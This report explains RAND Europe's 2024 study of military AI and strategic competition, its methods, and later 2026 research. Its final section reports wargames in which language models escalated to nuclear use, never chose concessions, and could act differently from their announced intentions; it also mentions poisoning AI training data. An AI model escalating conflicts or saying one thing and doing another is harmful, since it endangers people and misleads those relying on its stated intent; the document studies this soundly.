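# RAND Europe's 2024 study "Strategic competition in the age of AI"

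## What is the study, and how was it made?

*Strategic competition in the age of AI*, by Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), is a study of how military use of artificial intelligence could change competition, deterrence and conflict between states. Eleven RAND researchers on both sides of the Atlantic wrote it for RAND Europe, the European arm of RAND, a non-profit research institute that has worked for the American, British and other allied governments for more than 75 years. The lead author, James Black, was an assistant director of RAND Europe's defence and security research group. The study came out on 6 September 2024, and the British government published it on its website on 8 October as an "independent report".

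The Ministry of Defence's Defence AI & Autonomy Unit, which sets defence policy on AI, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office jointly commissioned "Strategic competition in the age of AI" in March 2024. They asked for a short scoping study and said that more detailed work would follow and would inform the UK's strategy for international engagement on military AI. The Foreign Office's involvement helps explain this focus on international engagement.

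The study is about the strategic level of war and policy, above single battles and campaigns, where states set goals and use all their power to reach them. The sponsors thought most earlier research had dealt with either the tactical level, where individual engagements happen, or non-military topics such as AI safety.

### The policy behind the commission

The commission followed from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), which has four objectives. Three are to make defence "AI ready", adopt AI at pace and scale, and strengthen the domestic industry that supplies it. The fourth is to shape AI developments worldwide "to promote security, stability and democratic values". As part of this fourth objective, the ministry undertook to champion strategic risk reduction, meaning dialogue that makes states less likely to misread each other or miscalculate.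 It also said it would consider extreme and even existential risks from AI, and promised to keep human political control of British nuclear weapons, whatever role AI comes to play in its strategic systems.

An official responsible for carrying out that fourth objective needs to know how military AI might affect relations between states, and which of those effects the UK could influence. RAND's two tasks, which matched these needs fairly closely, were to sketch a framework for sorting the strategic risks and opportunities, and then to identify, at a high level, ways of influencing them.

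### The gap the authors saw

Black and colleagues begin by arguing that the existing debate clusters at two extremes. The first is lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Debate about them is mostly about tactics, ethics and law. The second is global catastrophic risks, such as an AI at or above human level whose goals conflict with human survival, or AI that contributes to nuclear escalation or helps someone make a biological weapon.

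"Strategic competition in the age of AI" treats both topics as important but argues that the issues between them get overlooked: effects at the strategic level, opportunities as opposed to risks, and indirect consequences, which may be the largest in the long run. One example is AI in procurement, logistics and personnel systems, which could change what an armed force can do without being used anywhere near fighting. Another is how a whole defence organisation divides work between people and machines, a broader question than whether a human stays "in the loop" when a weapon fires. The study adds that responsible behaviour includes adopting military AI fast enough to deter or defeat an aggressor who is also using it.

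The study argued that policy debate had focused too long on autonomous weapons and tactical issues. Much of the apparent agreement with this view comes from the study's UK government sponsors and its lead author, Black. The Carnegie Council (2024) reported an emerging consensus on the point at the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held days after the study appeared. But the UK co-hosted the summit, and the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record that one of the UK's key objectives there was to widen the discussion to strategic stability and escalation. Black also took part. In 2025 the UK Government made a similar case to the United Nations, in a submission that called for rigorous assessment of the broader strategic implications of military AI.

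The study's own bibliography also complicates the complaint, because it shows that researchers had not ignored strategic effects. It includes a 2017 article by Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer on autonomous weapons and strategic stability, a 2019 volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on AI and nuclear risk, and a 2020 RAND report on deterrence in an age of "thinking machines". The narrower claim, that the team looked for a comprehensive or generally accepted framework to connect such work and found none, is better supported.

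"Strategic competition in the age of AI" also addresses a dispute within the AI field between people who worry mainly about existential risk and people who worry mainly about nearer harms such as bias, loss of privacy and inequality. It calls this a "false dichotomy" for policy makers, a phrase that also appears in the title of a January 2024 article by Heather Ashby listed in the bibliography. It argues that a possible threat to human survival deserves analysis and precautions even if its probability is low, because so much is at stake, and that present harms need practical rules now. It adds that the two are connected, since early choices about adoption and governance can set a course that is hard to leave later, and that major governments and technology firms together should have the resources and political attention to deal with both.

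The argument depends on that last step, which the authors assert without much support. It is plausible for the American government or a very large company, but less obviously true of a small policy unit in London, which will have to prioritise. The study itself later ranks the dangers, which would have little point if attention were not scarce.

### What the authors mean by AI

The study takes its definition of AI from the 2022 strategy, which calls it "a family of general-purpose technologies", any of which may let machines do tasks that normally need human or biological intelligence. A general-purpose technology is one that affects productivity across many sectors. Black and colleagues compare AI with electricity, the combustion engine and the internet.

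The study treats AI as a general-purpose technology, not a kind of weapon, and this shapes the rest of its analysis. If AI were a weapon, an analyst could count it, compare arsenals and perhaps propose a limit. But a general-purpose technology changes a country's economy, politics and public life as well as its forces, so it can have strategic effects that don't involve weapons. Private firms also develop most AI for commercial customers, and it spreads quickly. An assessment limited to military programmes would therefore miss much of what causes AI's strategic effects.

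Within the family the authors separate three kinds:

- Narrow AI does a specific task, such as recognising faces, within a limited range.
- Broad AI can carry knowledge and skills from one task or domain to another, but falls short of human performance.
- Strong AI, which includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks.

The scheme is rough, because the authors define broad AI partly by its lack of sentience, which is separate from capability. It has also dated. In 2024 they described AGI as a long-term research goal and "largely theoretical". By December 2025, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), the ministry's outside advisers wanted its updated policy to recognise developments that point towards AGI and address what these might mean for human control.

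The study's other basic term is "socio-technical system", which means that the results of AI depend on people and organisations as much as on the technology. People choose the training data, engineer the system and write the prompts. An organisation then has to fit the result into older equipment and existing habits, and regulators and the public have their own views about its use. The study lists obstacles that defence ministries in particular face: too few skilled staff, fragmented data, and procurement systems that were built for hardware and cannot keep up with software. Many AI specialists lack security clearances. Some object to military work altogether, as Google employees did over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Few ministers, officials or officers have deep technical knowledge.

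Two armed forces with access to the same model could therefore get very different results from it, so forecasting technical progress is not enough to forecast military effect. For this reason, the study maps a range of possible outcomes instead of predicting the most likely path, since its authors expected such predictions to be wrong.

### How the team gathered its evidence

The study took four weeks. RAND's project page for *Strategic competition in the age of AI* lists its inputs as about 200 academic and other sources chosen from a longlist of 1,500, interviews with more than 50 people, seven workshops or webinars, and two parliamentary inquiries that ran alongside the study. The team also repeatedly consulted the two sponsoring departments while developing its framework.

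RAND's in-house library produced the long-list of sources through structured keyword searches of open and subscription databases. Researchers selected the most relevant results and extracted information on four topics: the strategic implications of military AI, frameworks for regulating its effects, national approaches, and ways of reducing risk. They covered the national approaches of Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They also looked for lessons from other fields, including nuclear, chemical and biological arms control, climate change and outer space. The authors say they conducted a narrative review because they lacked time and resources. This method relies more on judgement than a systematic review, in which researchers fix their criteria for including and grading sources in advance so that another team could repeat the selection.

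The interviews took place online, lasted up to an hour and followed a set list of questions with room for follow-ups. An annex names the organisations of all 54 interviewees, though it withholds the names of 23 of the people. Some colleagues shared an interview, so the number of separate conversations was lower than 54. Grouped by employer, the list looks like this:

| Type of organisation | People | Largest groups |
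|---|---|---|
| UK government, agencies and armed forces | 19 | Ministry of Defence (5), GCHQ (4), Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (4) |
| Think tanks and research institutes | 16 | European Leadership Network (3) |
| Companies | 13 | Adarga (6), Palantir (2) |
| Universities | 4 | One person each |
| NATO and UN bodies | 2 | One person each |

The interview sample is heavily British. Three people came from American research organisations, and one each from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and Sciences Po in Paris. Nobody came from a Chinese or Russian institution, so the study's account of how those two states think about military AI is based on published material and Western experts' interpretations of it. Eight interviewees worked for the two departments that commissioned the study.

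The largest single group came from Adarga, a British AI company with a public-sector business, whose founder co-wrote a policy paper in the study's bibliography. Firms that sell AI to governments know a great deal about what stops armed forces from adopting it, but they also gain if adoption speeds up, which the study recommends. The list does not include Article 36, a British group that works for legal limits on weapons and whose director sits on the ministry's AI ethics panel. Consulting someone who disagrees could have tested the study's view that autonomous weapons get too much attention.

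The "external" workshops and inquiries were less separate from the study's team than that label implies. Black spoke at two of the seven events, in Paris on 30 January and at the Royal Navy's Strategic Studies Centre on 22 February, both before the month in which the study was commissioned. RAND co-organised a third with the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The other four covered nuclear stability, autonomy in land warfare, law and ethics, and confidence-building in the Indo-Pacific. Black also gave oral evidence to both parliamentary inquiries. One was a House of Lords inquiry into the lessons of the war in Ukraine, and the other produced the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024), which lists Black as a witness on 20 February with the academic Simona Soare and the retired air marshal Edward Stringer. The events and inquiries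 exposed the team to other people's thinking, but they are poor independent confirmation of the team's own.

### What such a method can support

A review of literature and interviews can show that informed people take a danger seriously and explain how they think it could arise. It can also combine the views of groups that rarely read each other's work, such as nuclear strategists and AI engineers. This is a reasonable method for a first overview of a subject, and four weeks was enough to make the overview fairly broad.

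This method cannot show how likely or how large any of the effects is. The team ran no wargames, experiments or statistical comparisons, and its methodology annex describes no vote, scoring rule or forecasting exercise for turning expert opinions into findings. Hearing the same worry from an official, an academic and a company director is also unreliable evidence for it, because all three may have got it from the same article. The study's statement that AI could shift the balance between attack and defence is a hypothesis that experts hold and the team did not test.

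Black and colleagues present their findings "not as definitive answers" but as a basis for further research, and warn that having only four weeks tightly limited how much data they could collect and how far they could develop and test the framework. They count "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects among their most important findings. RAND says all its research reports go through rigorous peer review. The quality reviewers thanked in the report were RAND colleagues, and both sponsors commented on drafts. The text shows small signs of haste, such as a concluding chapter that swaps the subjects of chapters 3 and 4.

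In the second chapter, the authors say that ranking the strategic risks and estimating when particular breakthroughs might come would need further work beyond the scope of so short a study. They still offer a table of priority issues as an "initial assessment". Busy readers are most likely to remember this table, but by the authors' own account it is among the least supported parts of the study.

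### Whether the promised work followed

"Strategic competition in the age of AI" proposes further work through wargames, scenario analysis, expert workshops to refine the framework, maps of how one risk feeds another, and comparisons of how well different states could turn military AI into a strategic advantage. Neither department appears to have published a follow-on study by December 2026. Either may have commissioned one for internal use, which would be normal for work on nuclear risk or rivals' weaknesses.

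Related work has appeared publicly under other names. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026), a book chapter, returns to the same themes with more emphasis on the dangers of a race for AGI. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) offers a new RAND framework, but for the American armed forces. The Foreign Office was among the bodies that supported or took part in the activities of GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI, which set out its advice in *Responsible by Design* (2025). The 2022 strategy is also due for revision. In December 2025, officials at the UK Ministry of Defence told their ethics advisers that the department needed to refresh its approach to AI because the technology and the threats had changed since 2022.

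## How does the study say AI changes competition between states?

Black and colleagues trace how military AI affects individual countries, how those effects change the international system, and how that system affects countries in turn. They start with strategic advantage, a position in which an actor is more likely than others to achieve its objectives in a contest, crisis or conflict. The actor is usually a state, but it can be a company or an armed group.

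### Potential and propensity

AI can alter an actor's strategic advantage by changing its potential or its propensity. Potential means raw resources, such as the actor's economy, population and armed forces, and propensity means how well it turns those resources into results. The actor's results in a particular contest also depend on luck and on what its opponents do.

A country with less potential can still come out ahead if it converts more of it. Suppose one country has 100 units of potential and converts 30 per cent, while a rival has 50 units and converts 70 per cent. The rival then leads by 35 to 30. These figures are invented, and the study contains no such figures. Until someone finds an independent measure of propensity, the reasoning risks being circular, because an analyst can always credit the winner of a contest with high propensity just because it won.

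Black and colleagues divide potential into four layers:

- **Society.** AI could improve health care, education and other public services, and with them trust in government. It could also spread disinformation that weakens trust and the public's willingness to fight.
- **Economy.** Higher productivity would leave more money for defence. But automation could cause mass unemployment in some industries, and an enemy could use faked material to disrupt financial markets or attack the models behind automated trading.
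- **Defence organisation.** The ministry, the forces and the arms industry could all run their finance, procurement and maintenance more efficiently, or fall behind competitors that do.
- **Military capability.** Examples include training in simulated environments, larger numbers of uncrewed vehicles, early warning of equipment faults, and robots that carry supplies over the last dangerous stretch to the front.

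Two of the four layers lie largely outside defence, so a country with an excellent military AI programme could still lose potential if automation reduced its tax revenue or damaged its politics.

Propensity depends on how a government makes, coordinates, carries out and signals its strategy. In making strategy, a government could use software to sort intelligence, play the opponent in a wargame, and eventually propose plans and test them in many simulations. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China have already used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard study group. Black and colleagues expect people to keep a larger role in strategy than in areas such as air combat, where jammed radio links and the need for instant reactions favour autonomy. Most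 strategic decisions allow more time, and choosing the right moment matters more than speed.

At the coordination stage, AI could translate between allies and help departments work together, though a government would also need much closer relations with the firms that supply and update its software. AI also affects the diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure that a government uses to carry out a strategy. For instance, it could help officials predict the effect of sanctions, and help the targets of sanctions evade them. AI could also make it easier or harder for states to signal their intentions and read other states' signals.

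Opponents will also attack AI systems. They can poison the data these systems learn from, exploit their blind spots, or make commanders stop trusting them. Black and colleagues therefore want armed forces to keep procedures that work without AI. They also quote the idea that AI could become "an actor, not just a factor" in strategy. Black (2025) applies this idea to warfighting in *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* and describes the present technological revolution as a cognitive one.

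### From one country to the international system and back

National gains and losses together change the international system, and Black and colleagues sort these changes into three types. AI can change who the important actors are and what they want, for example by giving technology firms more power. It can change how the system is governed through institutions, laws and norms. It can also change how actors deal with each other, from alliances to war.

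The authors also assess how AI might affect the intensity of competition, using a list of factors from earlier RAND work. They conclude that the net effect is uncertain, but most of the individual factors point towards more intense rivalry. AI puts extra strain on international institutions, governments are trying to separate their technology sectors, and channels for managing a crisis that involves military AI barely exist. The main argument on the other side is that shared dangers give rivals a reason to cooperate, but the authors doubt that states can keep such cooperation separate from their wider quarrels.

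Changes in the system then affect each country's potential again. The study illustrates this with two loops for the UK, which the authors call simplified. The vicious one runs as follows:

1. Poor economic growth limits British spending on AI.
2. Authoritarian states, with fewer ethical constraints, gain the upper hand in AI.
3. Hostile actors use AI to spread disinformation against British institutions and markets.
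4. The resulting social and political volatility frustrates efforts to limit the effects of climate change.
5. Climate change drives conflict and migration, which disrupt supply chains and hold back growth again.

In the virtuous loop, the UK leads in responsible military AI and uses its defence resources more efficiently. Its forces become better at deterring threats and helping in emergencies. Greater global security brings prosperity, and British technology firms attract the money and talent to extend the UK's lead.

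Both loops pass through every level of the framework. In the vicious one, weak growth reduces potential, the shift towards authoritarian states changes the international balance, and disinformation damages British society. But each link is only a possibility, and the whole loop is less likely than any single link. If each of the five links had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 17 per cent. The fourth link looks especially weak, because political turmoil in one middle-sized country would have little effect on the world's climate. The virtuous loop has a similarly weak link between better British forces and greater global security.

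### Competing in AI and competing through it

Black and colleagues separate competition for advantage *in* AI from competition for advantage *through* AI. The first is a contest to build the best systems, which makes computing power, data and skilled people critical resources. In the second, states use AI to compete for something else, such as better intelligence, a stronger economy or victory in a war.

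A country can be strong in developing AI but slow to put it to military use, or the reverse. Ukraine started from a low base in AI, but after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 it brought AI and autonomous systems into service faster than almost any other country, and it created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems. American companies lead the field in AI, but *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, thinks his department has historically used too little of it.

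Black keeps both this distinction and the socio-technical view of AI in his 2026 chapter.

### How long could an advantage last?

The study gives four reasons to doubt that the first to adopt AI would gain a large and lasting advantage. The case for rapid adoption would be strongest if they did.

Technology may not decide who wins. Western strategists have tended to believe that new technology can revolutionise warfare, whereas Russian, Chinese and Iranian traditions put more weight on political will, popular support and indirect methods.

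Even when technology helps a state win battles, it may not be enough to win the war. Black and colleagues observe that the United States and the UK have had clear technological superiority in every war they have fought since 1945, and have won most of the battles but not all of the wars. Afghanistan is an example of a war they did not win.

The third doubt is whether moving first brings an advantage. Historically, the first country to field a new technology has often gained less from it than later ones, which learned from its mistakes or found countermeasures. AI spreads especially easily because private firms develop it for customers everywhere. Russian and Ukrainian forces, for example, have quickly copied each other's tactics for commercial drones. The authors expect a longer lead in specialised military systems, such as battle-management software, because the algorithms stay classified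 and are hard for outsiders to work out.

This argument is weaker when the classified system contains a commercial model. In January 2026 Annett and Giordano described the Pentagon's plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on its classified networks. Rivals may be able to buy or build something similar, so any lasting secrets would be the military data, the connections to sensors and weapons, and how the forces use the model.

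The fourth doubt is about ethics. Western officials often complain that their forces face ethical limits that authoritarian rivals ignore. The study replies that rivals may not in fact use AI very differently, that lower standards may not bring a decisive advantage, and that other capabilities could counter them. It adds that responsible use helps a government keep its legitimacy at home and abroad. The British government's 2025 strategic defence review was more pessimistic on the first point, judging competitors "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards", according to The Conversation's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* (2025). Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that breaking the standards would help them win. But the study is inconsistent about this, since its vicious loop for the UK assumes that fewer ethical constraints do help authoritarian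 states get ahead.

Together, the four doubts weaken the case for racing ahead more than the case for keeping up. A one-year lead could still matter a great deal if a war started during that year.

### Who stands to gain?

The authors expect the effects to differ by size, by system of government, and between states and other actors.

| Actor | Main opportunities | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Superpowers (US and China) | More talent, data, computing power and money than anyone else | Size can make them slow, and their rivalry could spiral |
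| Middle powers | Specialising, leading small coalitions, mediating between rivals | Too small to do everything, and at risk of having to choose a side |
| Small states | Moving quickly, focusing on home defence, making up for small forces | Little room for mistakes, and exposed to larger states' choices |
| Democracies | Attracting talent, start-ups and allies | Open to disinformation, with privacy concerns that limit the use of data |
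| Authoritarian states | Surveillance, power to compel firms, exports of repressive technology | Rulers who discourage initiative and unwelcome facts may use AI badly |
| AI firms | Profit, and influence over rules and armed forces | Staff who object to military work |
| Armed groups | Propaganda, planning of attacks, cheap drones | States can use AI against them too |

Small states do surprisingly well in this comparison. Singapore, Israel, Switzerland, Finland and the Netherlands all rank highly in the 2024 Global AI Index, which the study reproduces. The first four also have conscription and a tradition of involving the whole society in defence, and they can design their systems for a few specific threats. According to the Belfer Center paper, smaller states also benefit because they can now license commercial models for military use instead of paying to build their own, though this makes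 them dependent on a foreign supplier.

In 2024 Black and colleagues judged that the United States and its military had a substantial lead in AI, but that many trends favoured China. Much of their evidence for the trends came from academic publishing. China overtook the United States in the number of AI papers in 2006 and in total citations in 2020, although the average American paper still received 70 per cent more citations than the average Chinese one.

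The United States still leads, at least in the most capable public models. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places. But the best Chinese models are only months behind, and armed forces usually need years to adopt new equipment. The ranking also doesn't measure military use. According to the RAND Europe study, China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which draws civilian firms into military work, was far less seamless than outsiders feared. Belfer Center researchers, however, think the policy puts China in a position to gain significant long-term advantages from military AI.

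Black's view of this rivalry has shifted somewhat. The 2024 study treated "arms race" language with caution, saying that some experts considered it reductive. By 2026, Black was writing about an escalating race for AGI.

**State influence over AI firms.** The study describes defence ministries as customers with little bargaining power in a market that private companies run mainly for civilian buyers. It warns that a ministry could become locked in to one supplier, and that firms could gain too much influence over the rules. It also says that China can compel its companies to help, while democracies mostly have to persuade theirs.

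A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has complicated that contrast. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), describes both rulings.

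The American government can punish a firm that sets conditions, so it has more power than the study suggests, though the courts disagree about the limits of that power. It has not shown that it can force an unwilling firm to supply what it wants, and its power comes partly from having other suppliers. The UK is a much smaller customer. If the American government is worried about suppliers' influence over their own models, a government that relies on foreign suppliers should be even more worried.

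**Armed groups and biological weapons.** Black and colleagues feared that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, but added that early evidence suggested these fears were "overstated with the current generation of LLMs" (large language models). They cited work by their RAND colleagues, including Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. In that experiment, teams playing attackers wrote plans using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts who graded the plans found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were.

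Other RAND researchers soon challenged this reassurance. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models released in 2024 could already guide a user through difficult laboratory work, and that earlier tests had underestimated them. As a precaution, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. Neither source shows that AI has enabled an attack. Still, the study's judgement applied only to the models of its time, and it would be a mistake to extend it to the much more capable models of 2026.

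### The UK's position

The UK came fourth in the 2024 index, behind the United States, China and Singapore. It ranked fifth for talent but 24th for infrastructure and 40th for operating environment. Black and colleagues list its strengths as talent, basic research, some applications of AI, and expertise in safety, law and ethics. It also has more AI companies than any other European country. Its weaknesses include limited computing power, high energy costs, and a shortage of finance for companies that want to grow without selling to a foreign buyer. The standard example of such a sale is Google's purchase of the London company DeepMind in 2014.

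In *Written evidence submitted by RAND Europe*, submitted to the House of Commons inquiry, Jouan reports that the UK had the sixth-highest number of supercomputers in the world in 2022, with 15, but ranked only tenth in computing performance. Jouan also writes that the Ministry of Defence has great power over a submarine supplier, which has few other customers, but very little over an AI company that can sell to the whole world. The ministry's procurement system copes badly with software, partly because it tends to fix technical requirements before it starts buying. Promising firms can run out of money while they wait for a contract.

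Two of the study's authors, Black and Ondrej Palicka, helped prepare this evidence, so it isn't an independent check on the study. Even so, the study lists the regulatory environment among the UK's weaknesses, while Jouan lists it among the strengths.

According to the study, the UK has a good deal of potential, especially in research, but often fails to turn it into large companies or military equipment. More research funding alone would not solve that problem. The ministry's buying habits and the supply of finance for growing firms probably matter at least as much.

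## How could military AI weaken deterrence, and which dangers rank highest?

Better military AI might not make the UK or its allies safer, because rivals might respond in ways that make war more likely. A state deters an attack by convincing its opponent that the attack would fail (deterrence by denial) or would bring unbearable retaliation (deterrence by punishment). Either way, the opponent must judge the state's strength and intentions correctly, and AI could make that harder.

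Black and colleagues divide strategic stability into crisis stability, where neither side in a crisis has a strong incentive to strike first, and arms race stability, where rivals have no strong incentive to build up weapons against each other. Most of the mechanisms in the study threaten crisis stability.

### How a crisis could escalate

Machines can make some decisions much faster than a cabinet can. If one side's forces speed up, the other side's leaders may feel they must do the same, which makes it harder to calm a crisis in the usual way, by slowing military movements to leave time for diplomacy. Leaders who don't know how much their opponent has automated might rush even if it has automated nothing. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report from a Washington think tank, describes AI as cutting decision timelines "from days to minutes" and urges American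 forces to reorganise to keep ahead of China. Each side therefore has a sound military reason to speed up, even if both would be safer going slowly.

A second problem is that nobody can see software from outside. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but it can't show whether a person or a program controls a drone. Even a correct judgement of a system's autonomy could quickly become outdated after a software update. Governments may also have reasons to keep rivals uncertain. In the Atlantic Council report *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) recommends that NATO hide its sensitive AI systems in a "black box" as a form of deterrence. This might make an attacker more cautious, but it would also add to the uncertainty that worries Black and colleagues.

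"Strategic competition in the age of AI" also warns of false beliefs about who gains by striking first. AI could make attacks more accurate and lethal, and a government that believes this favors striking first, rightly or not, may fear losing its weapons before it can use them. It may also overrate its own new systems, which may have been publicized more than tested.

The following example, which is not from the study, shows how a belief about AI can matter even if it is wrong. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 if its enemy strikes first, 40 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither attacks. If it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 100 × *p*, so striking first looks better once *p* passes 40 per cent. If its generals believe that AI has cut the loss from striking first to 20, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. A government that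 puts the chance of attack at 30 per cent would then switch from waiting to striking, even if the generals are wrong. If the enemy learns what the generals believe, it has more reason to fear an attack and to consider striking first itself.

The same arithmetic can favour peace. Suppose the government is confident that most of its forces would survive, so that being struck first would mean a loss of only 50. If striking first still means a loss of 40, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. This is why nuclear powers value a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

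AI could reduce that confidence. Better sensors and analysis might find submarines, which carry nuclear missiles because they are hard to find. AI inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and order nuclear use, could make errors or give hackers a way in. Even AI outside NC3, such as in conventional weapons, could make leaders doubt that their nuclear forces would survive. States with the least secure arsenals may then accept the riskiest automation, such as a "dead hand" that retaliates if the leadership is dead. It could strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain, but it could also fire by mistake.

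The danger of an attack on command networks depends partly on how effective cyberattacks are. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He expects AI to change that, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts.

Deception adds to all these problems. Deepfakes could start a confrontation without any real cause, or make leaders distrust genuine reports and rely on instinct. A state could also carry out an attack, such as a drone strike on a pipeline, and blame a malfunction or a hacker from a third country. The victim would have to choose a response without knowing whether the attack was deliberate, and its allies might disagree about whether it was.

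### The case that AI could help

Black and colleagues set several possible benefits against these dangers. AI could detect threats earlier, give leaders more accurate information, help them understand how an opponent's leaders think, and help them handle several crises at once. Some advocates add that machines don't get tired or emotional. Earlier warning would give leaders more time, the opposite of the first danger above, but they would keep it only if neither side's forces used it to move faster.

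AI could also help identify who was behind a deniable attack. In 2022 the British and American defence ministries used declassified and open-source intelligence to expose Russian plans to stage attacks in Ukraine and blame them on others, known as "false flag" attacks. AI tools could search satellite images and commercial data for similar evidence without revealing secret sources. But exposure has limits as a deterrent, since Russia invaded anyway.

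AI could also help check whether states are keeping to arms control agreements, including by detecting nuclear tests. Verification would do the most for trust, but it is probably the hardest benefit to get because it depends on rivals being willing to share sensitive information, whereas a state can improve its early warning alone.

RAND's later work also reaches mixed conclusions about the overall effect. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) drew on five expert workshops and concluded that AI could improve detection and crisis response but could also help states and armed groups develop more destabilising weapons.

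### Arms races and the balance between attack and defence

The study is cautious about "arms race" language for two reasons. The AI sectors of rival countries, including the United States and China, are deeply linked, and the phrase could help to create the race it describes. Writers in the United States, China and Russia all worry that their own country is falling behind, and they sometimes take boasts about foreign military programmes at face value. This could create a security dilemma, in which each side arms itself for protection and the other sees a threat.

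The warning is plausible, but avoiding the phrase would not remove the rivalry. Kunertova's report includes a scenario in which hype drives strategy and countries race for "phantom AI advantages". To avoid that, governments would need good intelligence about their rivals' real capabilities, which is hard to get when those capabilities are software.

Whether AI favours attack or defence is also uncertain. According to the 2024 study, AI might support fast, mobile warfare, or it might make troops so hard to hide and concentrate that war becomes a slow process of attrition. In their January 2026 RAND study, Burdette and colleagues examine four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They suggest that American forces should use AI to support mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack and "mission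 command", in which local commanders decide how to carry out their orders.

AI could help hide military forces as well as find them, which complicates the fear that it will make everything visible. ScienceBlog's *next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a RAND team's idea of "fog of war machines", AI systems that direct decoys to hide a force from the enemy. If hiding keeps up with finding, nuclear forces may be safer than the 2024 study suggested, although the RAND team's argument is about military forces in general. Better concealment would also make it easier to misread an opponent. The team's work is less reassuring about arms races, because robots that an army can store for years, like missiles, could make a larger force cheaper to build.

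### What happens when language models play nuclear crises?

The 2024 study noted that AI agents in past wargames had taken more risks and behaved more aggressively than people, but said future systems might differ. Researchers have since tested newer models, and the results varied widely depending on the design.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Payne is a strategy scholar at King's College London whom the RAND team had interviewed. On each turn both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

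At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for limited strikes on military targets) in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because a random accident built into the game escalated a lesser strike or threat by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

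GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75 per cent of those with deadlines. These results are better evidence for the "use it or lose it" problem than for the worry about decision time, because a player facing certain defeat when the game ended had little reason to hold back, and the deadline didn't reduce the model's time to think.

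The game's rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics, and that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and varied which real country the model was advising. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Recommendations to threaten or use them made up 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

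Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure is a share of games, while the other is a share of single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision independently carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. That is half of what Payne found, so the rules, the models and the build-up of hostility over many turns probably explain much of the rest.

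The models' answers to the benchmark also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models recommended nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries' real nuclear strategies differ too.

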